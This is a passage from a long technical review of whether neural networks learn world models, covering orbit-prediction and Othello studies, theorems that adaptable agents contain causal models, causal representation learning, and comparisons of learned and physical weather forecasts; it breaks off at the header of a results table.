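Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set. If the network's predictions follow no simple formula, the search can return a different formula each time even if the network doesn't contain five laws. The learner with the true state also worked without a law, by combining the forces from the two labelled cases with the most similar states. The comparison therefore shows that the labels were enough for a learner that already had the state, and that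 the network didn't extrapolate this way.

The test also requires predicting forces that depend on a planet's mass, which its orbit barely reveals. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but the planet is proportionally harder to move, so its orbit is almost unchanged. In the simulations, planets' masses vary up to ten-thousandfold, and the forces vary with them. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by labelling two points in every test system, from which a learner could work out the effect of the masses. The problem also doesn't apply to the solar-system test, where they rescaled the forces separately for each planet. In a further test with two bodies of similar mass, whose motions do reveal the ratio of the masses, the formula for the network's force predictions was m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong. The network clearly predicted forces badly, but it is less clear why.

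Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did badly when they had to fill in missing forces using ten examples per system, without being told that the numbers were forces.

### Enough of the board

In the line task, the networks' scores fell as the number of positions rose from two to five, and the transformer consistently did worst. In Othello, a transformer trained on games scored 0.703 for giving the same label to sequences that lead to the same board and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer scored higher on both, at 0.708 and 0.843, so by this measure the network learned nothing about the board from learning to play legal moves.

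Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks keep only enough of the state to find the legal next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its board frequently matched those on the true board. The transformer was also worse at separating boards with the same legal moves (0.458) than boards with different ones (0.625). On the line, such a network would treat positions 2, 3 and 4 as one.

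The idea is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. Othello-GPT's activity encoded nearly the entire board, and editing the encoded board changed its moves. Vafa and colleagues' own results also show that training on games helped. After fine-tuning to judge which colour had more discs, a transformer previously trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training.

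They report that networks with better probe scores did better on such tasks, but they give the correlations without a sign. The correlations with accuracy, recalculated from the published scores, are negative for all three tasks, so networks with better probe scores did worse. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks useful information about the state.

### Ellipses or forces

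*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the problem to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. Every token starts as a random list of numbers, so at first neighbouring bins are no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

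The network learned the bins' positions only roughly. When Liu and colleagues estimated each bin's coordinate with a weighted sum of the values in its token's embedding, R² was 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a map can hardly calculate distances, let alone forces. In a simpler problem with sine waves, they found that doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

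An alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors build up when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. They corrected this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while still requiring the correct next position. With the best noise level, networks using ordinary numbers predicted better than those using tokens, whatever the amount of data.

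They then varied the network's memory, the number of past positions it could use, and ran linear probes for the force and for the size and shape of the ellipse:

| Memory | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 | more accurate |

With a long memory, the network represented Kepler's ellipses more precisely, and with a short one, Newton's forces. A little algebra shows why. If the time step Δt is short, then

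next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed. A network given only two positions must compute the last term, which depends on the acceleration, or the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue it.

Remembering two positions was enough partly because of Newtonian mechanics and partly because Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varies tenfold. Two positions don't reveal the mass, so a network would need at least three to calculate the acceleration.

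The long-memory network's better predictions also complicate the idea that the Newtonian model is more reliable. Fitting ellipses works better on further orbits of the same kind because it averages out noise, but an ellipse is of little use if a rocket engine fires or a second star passes by. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian model to handle unfamiliar situations better, but they didn't test this. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the study, Liu points out that people catch balls without solving Newton's equations, and that several world models can fit a narrow task equally well.

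### When fine-tuning erases what a network learned

Vafa and colleagues' test could also fail because fine-tuning changes the network being tested. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment with a linear probe, which left the trained network's weights unchanged. Over 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the correlation between the probe's reading and the true force averaged 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. After they fine-tuned the whole network to predict forces, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of the planet's speed and distance but not of the masses.

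They blame narrow fine-tuning data in which every star has the mass of the sun. That fits the solar-system test but doesn't explain the failure in the larger test, where the stars' masses ranged from half to five times the sun's.

The frozen network didn't contain a clean copy of Newton's law either. The probe's correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its readings for Uranus were off by about 70%. The best formula for its output had a 1/r² term plus a leftover expression built from sines.

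Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested a network that predicted a simulated supernova explosion badly. A probe on the network's frozen activity estimated the energy with an average error of 140%. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, because the network learned the answer from the new labels. An adaptation test therefore measures the combined effect of the starting network, the new data and the training method. This is still useful to someone who plans to fine-tune a network, since they will be using the fine-tuned version.

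Neither reply shows that the networks use the forces they represent. To test this, researchers would have to edit a network's representation of the force and check whether the predicted path changes to match, as others did with discs in Othello-GPT. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes an earlier study of oscillating systems that used both causal and correlational criteria. The researchers concluded that a transformer internally computed a matrix exponential, a standard tool for such problems.

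### General assumptions instead of laws

Liu and colleagues' repairs suggest a compromise between writing the rules by hand and leaving everything to training. People can build in the general assumptions that nearby places are similar, that small errors shouldn't grow, and that the next state depends on the recent past. These assumptions partly specify a world model, because they limit which transition rules the network can learn without giving the rule itself. Engineers can also build in more. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pablo Lemos and others in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravitation from orbits.

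The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* adds that without such assumptions the correct model is "impossible to learn". This claim is too strong, because both the long-memory network and Internò and colleagues' network represented forces approximately.

The best evidence that general assumptions improve reliability comes from a simpler world. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, trained networks on 8×8 grids of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and how many of its eight neighbours are black, so a table of 18 entries specifies the whole rule. The networks saw eight frames produced by an unfamiliar rule and had to predict the next eight without error. One standard network predicted 96.3% of cells correctly but only 18.9% of whole sequences.

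Small changes to the networks' input made a large difference. One transformer predicted 99.9% of sequences correctly, up from 25.8%, when each cell's token also included the cell's neighbourhood in the previous frame. On a single known rule, the Game of Life, another improved from 39.1% to 100% when it received each cell's row and column instead of its place in one long list. Guo and Liu summarise this as "Structure buys reliability, not capability", because a larger standard transformer reached 85.6% on unfamiliar rules without such help. However, the researchers knew exactly what structure their grids had. A third change, which made the network settle each frame before predicting the next, greatly improved results on the Game of Life but hardly affected those on simulated billiards.

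People can check an assumption such as locality without reading the rule that a network learns under it. An explicit model would let them check more, but it would take much more work to build. A mistaken assumption can remove information the network needs, as a two-position memory would when stars' masses vary. Liu warns that a hard limit on memory would also harm video generators, which have to keep a scene consistent for a long time. He suggests giving only part of the network a short memory, or training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, where fitting ellipses fails.

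Wider training alone doesn't guarantee that a network will learn such assumptions. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) used data from 316 physical equations to test four networks pretrained to fill in tables. These networks predicted better than the six alternatives but showed no sign of using physical units, which limit how quantities can combine in any valid law.

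Assumptions also can't identify a law when the data fit more than one. In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) compare gravity, which weakens as 1/r², with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to r. If both produce an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 1, an object circling at that distance with a speed of 1 follows exactly the same path under both laws, so even an endless, perfect recording can't distinguish them. Liu and colleagues' assumptions can't distinguish them either, because both laws are smooth over the observed distances and predict motion from the recent past alone.

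A model written as code can also predict accurately with the wrong law. In an example from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of simulated worlds with unusual physics, a language model wrote a program with an inverse-square force. The program's predicted positions had a mean squared error of only 0.0005, but the simulated world followed a different law.

Elongated orbits would distinguish between Yuan and Liu's two forces, because gravity puts the star at a focus of the ellipse and the spring-like force puts it at the centre. Releasing an object from rest at a distance of 2 would also distinguish between them, since its initial acceleration is 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring-like force. If the recordings contain only circles at one distance, someone has to run an experiment like this to tell the forces apart.

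## Learning causal variables from data

Releasing an object from rest to see which force acts on it is an intervention, and interventions can also reveal which variables cause which. Two recent theorems use this idea to show what a competent agent must have learned about its environment. In related work, researchers try to give networks such knowledge deliberately. They assume that the data come from a few causes, which the network has to identify.

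### Observing storks and releasing them

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, give the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe fairly well. Suppose that half of all regions are rural, and that the regions have these (invented) characteristics:

| | Share with many storks | Share with a high birth rate |
|---|---|---|
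| Rural regions | 80% | 60% |
| Urban regions | 20% | 20% |

Suppose also that storks and births have no effect on each other. A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, then looks like this:

storks ← rural → births

A region with many storks has an 80% chance of being rural, so its chance of a high birth rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 52%. For a region with few storks, the chance is 28%. Now suppose that someone releases storks until every region has many. Half of the regions are still rural, so the chance of a high birth rate is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40%. It would also be 40% if someone removed all the storks. Researchers write "do" for an intervention:

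P(high births | many storks) = 0.52

P(high births | do(many storks)) = 0.40

The graph shows how to get the second number. It splits the probability of any combination of facts into one factor per variable:

P(rural) × P(storks | rural) × P(births | rural)

An intervention on storks removes the middle factor and leaves the other two unchanged. Someone with data only on storks and births can calculate the 52% but not the 40%, because the data would fit either storks bringing babies or babies attracting storks.

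Each factor describes a mechanism, the process by which a variable's causes determine its value. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that mechanisms carry over to new situations better than correlations do, and illustrate this with weather stations. Suppose that in two countries, 90% of high stations and 20% of low ones are cold. Half of the stations are high in the first country, and a fifth are high in the second. Altitude then affects temperature in the same way in both countries, but the chance that a cold station is high is 82% in the first and 53% in the second. A system that has learned how altitude affects temperature can therefore keep that rule when it moves to the other country.

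### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it stays close to optimal under a wide enough range of changes to its environment. The agent's payoff depends on its decision and on the environment. A change can fix, shift or flip the value of any variable in the environment, or it can be a random choice between several such changes. The agent knows the possible changes and their probabilities but can't practise in the new conditions.

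The theorem assumes that each variable has a finite number of values, that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff, and that the best decision depends on how likely different conditions are. It also excludes a negligible set of environments in which effects cancel out exactly. If these assumptions hold and the agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions are enough to calculate the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence its payoff.

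The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that an agent bets on whether a region has a high birth rate, without seeing the region, and wins 1 if it is right. With probability q, the organisers fill the region with storks. Otherwise, they make the birth rate high by some other means. The chance of a high birth rate is

0.4q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.6q

The best bet is "high" when q is below 5/6 and "low" when it is above. An observer who sees the agent switch at 5/6 can calculate the 0.4. If the agent also switches at 5/6 when the organisers remove storks instead of adding them, the observer can conclude that storks make no difference. An agent that relied on the correlation would use 0.52 in place of 0.4 and bet "high" for every q. When q is 1, it would win 40% of its bets instead of 60%.

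Real agents aren't perfect, so Richens and Everitt allow some regret, the difference between the agent's average payoff and the best possible one. If the agent's regret can be up to 0.05 per bet, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.79 and q = 0.875, and the observer can only tell that the true value of 0.4 lies between 0.37 and 0.43. In general, when the regret is small, the possible error grows in proportion to it, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient for choosing well after such changes.

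The theorem doesn't imply that training will produce a causal model. If several causal graphs fit the training data equally well, as they do when the data covers only storks and births, no training method can guarantee an agent that adapts to all these changes.

### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require explicit representations of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reply in *General agents contain world models* with a theorem about agents that pursue multi-step goals. If such an agent is good enough at a varied set of goals, one can calculate approximate transition probabilities for its environment from its choices alone.

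For example, suppose that the robot on the line of five positions has slippery wheels. When it tries to move right from position 3, it reaches position 4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays where it is. An experimenter gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Move left first. Then try the move from position 3 to position 4 a hundred times, returning to position 3 as needed, and succeed at most k times.
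- Move right first. Then make the same hundred attempts and succeed more than k times.

The robot's first move shows which option it has chosen. It should move right first if k is 50, because it will almost certainly succeed more than 50 times, and left first if k is 95. As the experimenter raises k, a perfect agent switches at 80, the median number of successes, so the experimenter can estimate the probability as 80/100 without looking inside the agent or training a probe.

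Let P be the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate. Let n be the depth of the goals, meaning the number of subgoals in sequence, and suppose that the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A hundred attempts correspond to a goal depth of 201. At that depth, the error in the robot example is at most 0.04 for a perfect agent and at most 0.057 for an agent that is only half as successful as possible (δ = 0.5). At a depth of 21, or ten attempts, the limit for a perfect agent rises to 0.13. Goal depth therefore affects the limit on the error more than a moderate failure rate does.

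The proof assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it. For each transition, the agent needs to be good at only about as many either-or goals as there are values of k, rather than at every possible goal.

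Richens and colleagues tested agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth tested, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The extracted model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny and randomly generated.

### Patchy competence, patchy model

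Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't derive useful bounds on the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, and the same action can be best under many different sets of probabilities.

Agents with longer goals can also lack knowledge of rare events. Suppose one move in a thousand breaks the robot's axle, and someone can always repair it. In a hundred attempts, the axle most likely never breaks. A perfect agent would make the same choices on the either-or goals for any probability of breakage from zero to about 0.7%. The bound allows an error of 0.3 percentage points, three times the true probability. Yet a reliability claim may most need to cover rare events that do great damage.

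The two theorems also concern different kinds of adaptability. A transition model is enough for new goals in the same environment. But when two variables change in the same time step, the transition probabilities generally don't show which affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

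Both theorems support Marcus's first premise, that dependable reasoning in varied situations requires a causal model. They don't support his conclusion that the model must be explicit, because they apply regardless of how the agent works internally. They also can't show that a particular system is reliable, because they assume what would have to be shown, that it performs well across a wide range of goals or changes. So they guarantee nothing about a system like Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks, which rarely broke the rules in ordinary games but often failed after unusual openings.

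### Leaving the causes to the data

If adaptable agents need causal models, engineers could try to build them in. Cyc's staff wrote down both the variables and the relations between them. Most statistical methods for finding causes automate only the search for relations, starting from a list of measured variables such as altitude and temperature. A robot's camera instead supplies millions of pixel values, and a single pixel is rarely useful as a causal variable.

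Schölkopf and colleagues therefore propose causal representation learning, in which a system learns the variables too. People supply the general form of the model:

- A small number of hidden causal variables generate the data.
- A causal graph connects these variables, with a separate mechanism for each.
- Most changes in the environment affect only one or a few mechanisms.

The rest, including the variables themselves, has to be learned from the data. These assumptions are more abstract than those Liu and colleagues built into their orbit predictors, since they don't refer to space or time.

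The third assumption gives the system a criterion for choosing variables. In a good set, a change in the scene usually alters only a few of them. In Schölkopf and colleagues' example, a robot's finger moves and a cube falls. Many pixels change, but only the positions of the finger and the cube differ. Similarly, a change in lighting may alter every pixel but only one variable.

### Why observation can't identify the causes

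Even with these assumptions, several sets of variables may fit the data equally well. Researchers call the variables identifiable if enough data would determine them, apart from harmless differences such as their order or units.

Suppose that a network receives pictures of a lamp whose brightness, z₁, and height, z₂, vary independently. Each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The network could represent each picture with z₁ and z₂, but it could also use

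u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These are the same two variables rotated by 45 degrees. u and v are Gaussian with variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. The network can also redraw every picture exactly, because z₁ = (u + v)/√2 and z₂ = (u − v)/√2. So u and v satisfy every requirement that z₁ and z₂ do, and even an unlimited number of pictures can't show which pair is the true one.

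Changing u alone makes the lamp both brighter and higher. If a robot took u to be the brightness, it would wrongly predict that turning a dimmer switch also moves the lamp.

Gaussian variables make the algebra easy, but the same problem arises for any two independent continuous variables, because they can be rescaled until they are Gaussian, rotated, and then rescaled back.

An intervention distinguishes the original variables from the rotated ones. Suppose someone fixes the brightness at z₁ = 2 and takes more pictures while the height varies. Now z₁ is constant, but u = (2 + z₂)/√2 and v = (2 − z₂)/√2 both vary. Requiring one of the network's outputs to stay constant across the new pictures therefore rules out the 45-degree rotation. It allows only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, which at most swap the two variables or reverse their signs.

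### A theorem about fixing one variable at a time

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, turn this idea into a theorem. It has four main assumptions:

- Each observation is a polynomial function of the hidden variables, without noise, and different values of the variables always give different observations.
- The hidden variables can vary in every direction, so none is completely determined by the others.
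- An intervention fixes one hidden variable at a constant value, while the others still vary in every direction.
- The learner knows which observations come from the intervention, but not which variable it fixed or at what value.

The learner trains an encoder, which turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the numbers back into the observation. The decoder must be a polynomial of the same degree as the true function, and one of the encoder's outputs must stay constant throughout the intervention data. If the reconstruction is perfect, that output equals

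e × zᵢ + b

where zᵢ is the variable that the intervention fixed, and e and b are unknown constants. With one such intervention per variable, the learner recovers them all, except for their order, scale and starting point. Ahuja and colleagues assume nothing about the shape of the variables' distributions or the causal graph.

The proof first shows that each encoder output is a weighted sum of the hidden variables plus a constant. With one hidden variable z, an encoder output y and decoders of degree two, the true and learned decoders produce the same observations, so y and y² must both be polynomials of degree at most two in z. If y had degree two, y² would have degree four, so y must be a linear function of z. The same result holds for several hidden variables. The proof then uses the intervention data, where the chosen output stays constant while all the variables except zᵢ vary freely,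 so the weights on those other variables must be zero.

The function that maps hidden variables to camera images is rarely an exact polynomial. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) allows any smooth, invertible function instead, but places stronger requirements on the experiments. The learner must know how many hidden variables there are, have data from two different interventions on each one, and know which pairs of datasets come from interventions on the same variable. Each intervention must completely cut its variable off from its usual causes. Under these and some technical conditions, the data determine the causal graph, and each variable up to an unknown rescaling.

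Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that because the scale of the learned variables is arbitrary, the model can't predict the exact outcome of an intervention, although it preserves the strength of each causal influence. People would have to calibrate the variables against known measurements to make such predictions.

*Causal Component Analysis* (2023) notes that, without further assumptions, recovering every causal variable up to order and scale requires at least one intervention on each.

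### A test with coloured light

Researchers have mostly tested such methods on synthetic data they generated to satisfy their own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a real apparatus whose causes are known. The apparatus is a tunnel with a light source at one end, a camera, several sensors and two rotating polarizing filters. A computer controls five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters.

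The physics is simple, since the filters dim the light by a factor that depends on the squared cosine of the angle between them. A small neural network can produce realistic pictures from the five inputs. Ordinary networks trained on labelled pictures can also recover all five inputs, so the pictures contain the necessary information.

Gamella and colleagues tested three methods that learn without being given the answers as labels, and the developers of two of the methods helped with the tests. They also ran each method on data from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

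*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) proves that its method can recover both the variables and the graph under its assumptions. The method received 60,000 pictures, including 10,000 from an intervention on each input. The average correlation between the learned and true variables, where 1 is perfect, was 0.89 on simulated pictures but only 0.29 on real ones. The method also produced a very different graph in each of five runs, with an average of 7.6 errors, although five variables form only ten pairs. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to flickering lights and noisy sensors, because the method assumes that the same inputs always give the same picture.

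Another method compares different measurements of the same event to find the causes they share. It recovered the colours from the camera and the light sensors, but it couldn't recover the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, even though those sensors measure the angles almost directly. It failed because the part of the network that processed images did not extract the angles.

CITRIS, the remaining method, learns from sequences labelled with the input that was changed at each step. Each learned variable should account for nearly all the variation in its own input. On average, it accounted for only 9% in the real data and 12% in the simulated data. Because the result was also poor in simulation, noise in the real data can't be the main explanation. Gamella and colleagues couldn't find the cause.

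The test covered only one apparatus and three methods, and some of the methods might have succeeded with better training. The researchers also chose the causal relations between the inputs, so they mainly tested whether the methods could handle how a real device turns causes into measurements. But the task was much easier than interpreting a street scene, so people have little reason to trust the variables a method finds elsewhere if it fails here.

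### Newer results and experiments on cells

Newer methods have done well on data from the same kind of tunnel when people supply the variables. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) reports successfully identifying the five true causes of an infrared reading from 11 measured variables. *CDFM* (2026) describes a network that was trained only on synthetic data and recovered causal graphs well from the tunnel's measurements. Finding the variables in raw pictures seems to be harder.

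Good scores on synthetic data may also be misleading. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) examined the usual measures of whether a method has recovered the true variables and found that each fails in at least one common setting. Most studies report a single score without checking that the measure suits their data.

Biology provides data from real interventions on a large scale, because biologists can switch individual genes on or off in many thousands of cells and measure how the activity of other genes changes. In 2023, Jiaqi Zhang and others trained a model on such data to learn hidden causal variables, then used it to predict the effects of activating pairs of genes that it had not seen together. But nobody knows the true hidden variables in a cell, so good predictions can't confirm that the model found them.

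Good predictions are also hard to interpret without a simple baseline for comparison. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested several deep networks that predict the effects of changing genes. None beat simple baselines, such as predicting the effect of changing two genes by adding their separate effects. These networks weren't designed to find causal variables, so the result isn't direct evidence against causal representation learning, but any method in the field should also have to beat simple baselines.

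### What people still have to take on trust

On this evidence, causal representation learning doesn't yet support claims of reliability. It spares people from writing down every object and cause, but they must instead make assumptions about how the data arose, some of which are hard to check.

Researchers can check for noise by repeating a measurement with the same settings. It is much harder to check that an intervention affected exactly one hidden variable when the hidden variables are unknown. The light tunnel's computer has a separate control for each input, but anyone with such controls already knows the variables. Biologists can target a gene in a cell without knowing the hidden variables, but a single gene may affect several of them.

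The theorems also describe what unlimited data would determine, but often leave open how much data a method needs in practice. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026), for example, marks sample-size analysis as not applicable because it focuses mainly on theory. Gamella and colleagues argue that the theory is already quite advanced and that researchers should put as much effort into making the methods work as into theory.

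*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) argues that researchers should say which part of a causal model the data determine, and for what use. A more modest claim like this would be easier to test. For example, a team that wants to predict the effects of certain actions could withhold some interventions from training and check the model's predictions for them, without knowing the true variables. The test covers only the kinds of change that the team can make. If the temperature of the lights affected the pictures but stayed constant in all 60,000 of them, no method could learn its effect, and a perfect score on the held-out interventions wouldn't reveal the gap.

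## Weather forecasting: physical equations against learned models

Weather forecasters now run two kinds of model every day. Conventional models step physical equations forward in time, while learned models predict the next state of the atmosphere from patterns in decades of records. Both forecast the same events, so people can compare them directly. The learned models are usually more accurate on average, but a high test score can hide a gap in the training data, and researchers disagree about how well these models predict weather more extreme than any in that data.

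### Stepping equations across a grid

A conventional model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity of each cell. Forecasters estimate the current state by correcting an earlier forecast with new observations. A supercomputer then uses the equations of fluid motion and thermodynamics to calculate the state a few minutes later, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast period.

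For example, suppose that cells are 10 km wide and a west wind blows at 10 metres per second. In five minutes the air moves 3 km, or 0.3 of a cell. If a cell is at 20°C and its western neighbour is at 15°C, the cell's new temperature is

20 − 0.3 × (20 − 15) = 18.5°C

Real models combine many such terms. At five minutes a step, a ten-day forecast takes 2,880 steps.

Some important processes are too small for the grid to represent. HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), has cells roughly 10 km wide, wider than many storm clouds. Modellers therefore write approximate formulas, called parameterizations, that estimate the effect of the clouds in a cell from the cell's average temperature and humidity, and they tune these formulas by hand. As a result, only part of the model's hand-specified transition rule comes from well-tested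 laws. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call parameterizations the leading source of structural uncertainty in physical models.

### Learning the step from records

A learned model replaces these calculations with a network, N:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t))

Here x is the state of the global atmosphere and Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. The network's output becomes its next input, so a few dozen steps can cover two weeks. Most such networks train on about 40 years of ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF produced by combining observations with a physical model. Most also need a physical forecasting system to supply their starting state.

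These networks are learned simulators that let people read the predicted state at each step, such as the temperature over Paris, but not the rule that produced it.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones. The model represents the state of the weather as 84 quantities at each of about a million points around the globe. It predicts the next state from the last two, which are six hours apart, and 60 of these steps make a 15-day forecast. Random noise inside the network makes each run different, so a set of runs, called an ensemble, shows how uncertain the forecast is. If 10 of 50 runs bring hurricane winds to a city, the forecast probability is 20%.

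### Hurricane forecasts

In 2023 and 2024, the DeepMind model's five-day forecasts of cyclone position had an average error of 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physical ensemble and 335 km for GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model. The physical ensemble's error reached 230 km at about 3.75 days, so the new model gives forecasters the same accuracy about 30 hours earlier.

Earlier learned models predicted the strength of cyclones poorly because their training data, on a grid of about 28 km, blur the strongest winds. Alet and colleagues therefore also trained their model on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Its forecasts of wind speed three days ahead were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, a specialised American physical model with a much finer grid.

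The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. In 2026 it added DeepMind's to some of the multi-model averages that guide its forecasters, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). ECMWF's own learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, became operational in 2025.

In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says that DeepMind's model was already one of the best at predicting a storm's path and strength by the end of the 2025 Atlantic season. Michael Lowry, a meteorologist who has advised the center, calls it by far the best-performing computer model yet. The first Atlantic hurricane of 2026, Isaias, struck Florida in early October. Conventional models initially predicted that it would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted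 the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias is only one storm, so the averages over earlier seasons are stronger evidence.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a learned model can extrapolate to "gray swans", events that are physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. The researchers trained one version of FourCastNet, an earlier learned model, on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For the other versions, they removed Category 3 to 5 cyclones from the data, either worldwide or in one ocean basin. They then tested every version on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

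All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the version trained without strong cyclones from any basin could not forecast the Category 5 storms. Versions trained without strong cyclones from only one basin had some success in that basin, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

The average score therefore did not reveal the failure, just as Aguilar Martín's generated game programs passed every test while missing a rule. DeepMind's hurricane results don't refute this finding, because that model trained on thousands of real cyclones, including very strong ones. To challenge the finding directly, researchers would have to remove the strongest storms from that model's training data and repeat the test. The original experiment covers only one older network, so newer designs might extrapolate better.

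Learning from other regions can still be very useful. GraphCast, another DeepMind model, predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, though it underestimated the heaviest rain. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* attributes this success to learning from similar events elsewhere, not to extrapolation beyond the training data.

A storm can also be rare because of its path rather than its strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, a learned model, predicted typhoon paths better than physical models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

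### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). For each land grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Weather in 2020 broke heat records 162,751 times, cold records 32,991 times and wind records 53,345 times. One heatwave can account for many of these cases, since it covers many cells and lasts for days.

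Most of the learned models had smaller errors than HRES across all 2020 weather, but HRES did better than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The learned models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft cap near the old extreme. Zhang and colleagues attribute HRES's advantage on these events to its physical equations, which have no such cap.

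Other researchers have replied that the comparison favours HRES. These learned models give a single forecast, and their training minimises the average squared error, so the best output is the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose that when a physical model predicts a temperature 10 degrees above normal, the outcome is 6, 8 or 10 degrees above normal equally often, and only 10 breaks the record. A network trained this way should predict 8:

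| Forecast | Average squared error over all days | Error on record days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 degrees above normal | 2.7 | 2 |
| 10 degrees above normal | 6.7 | 0 |

The second forecast is worse overall but perfect on record days. Scoring forecasts only when an extreme event has happened rewards exaggeration, because it leaves out false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted both kinds of error. Zhang, who led the original comparison, was one of them. These are their results for 2022, combining forecasts from one to ten days ahead:

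| Model | Heat records missed | Heat-record forecasts that were false alarms | Wind records missed | Wind-record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
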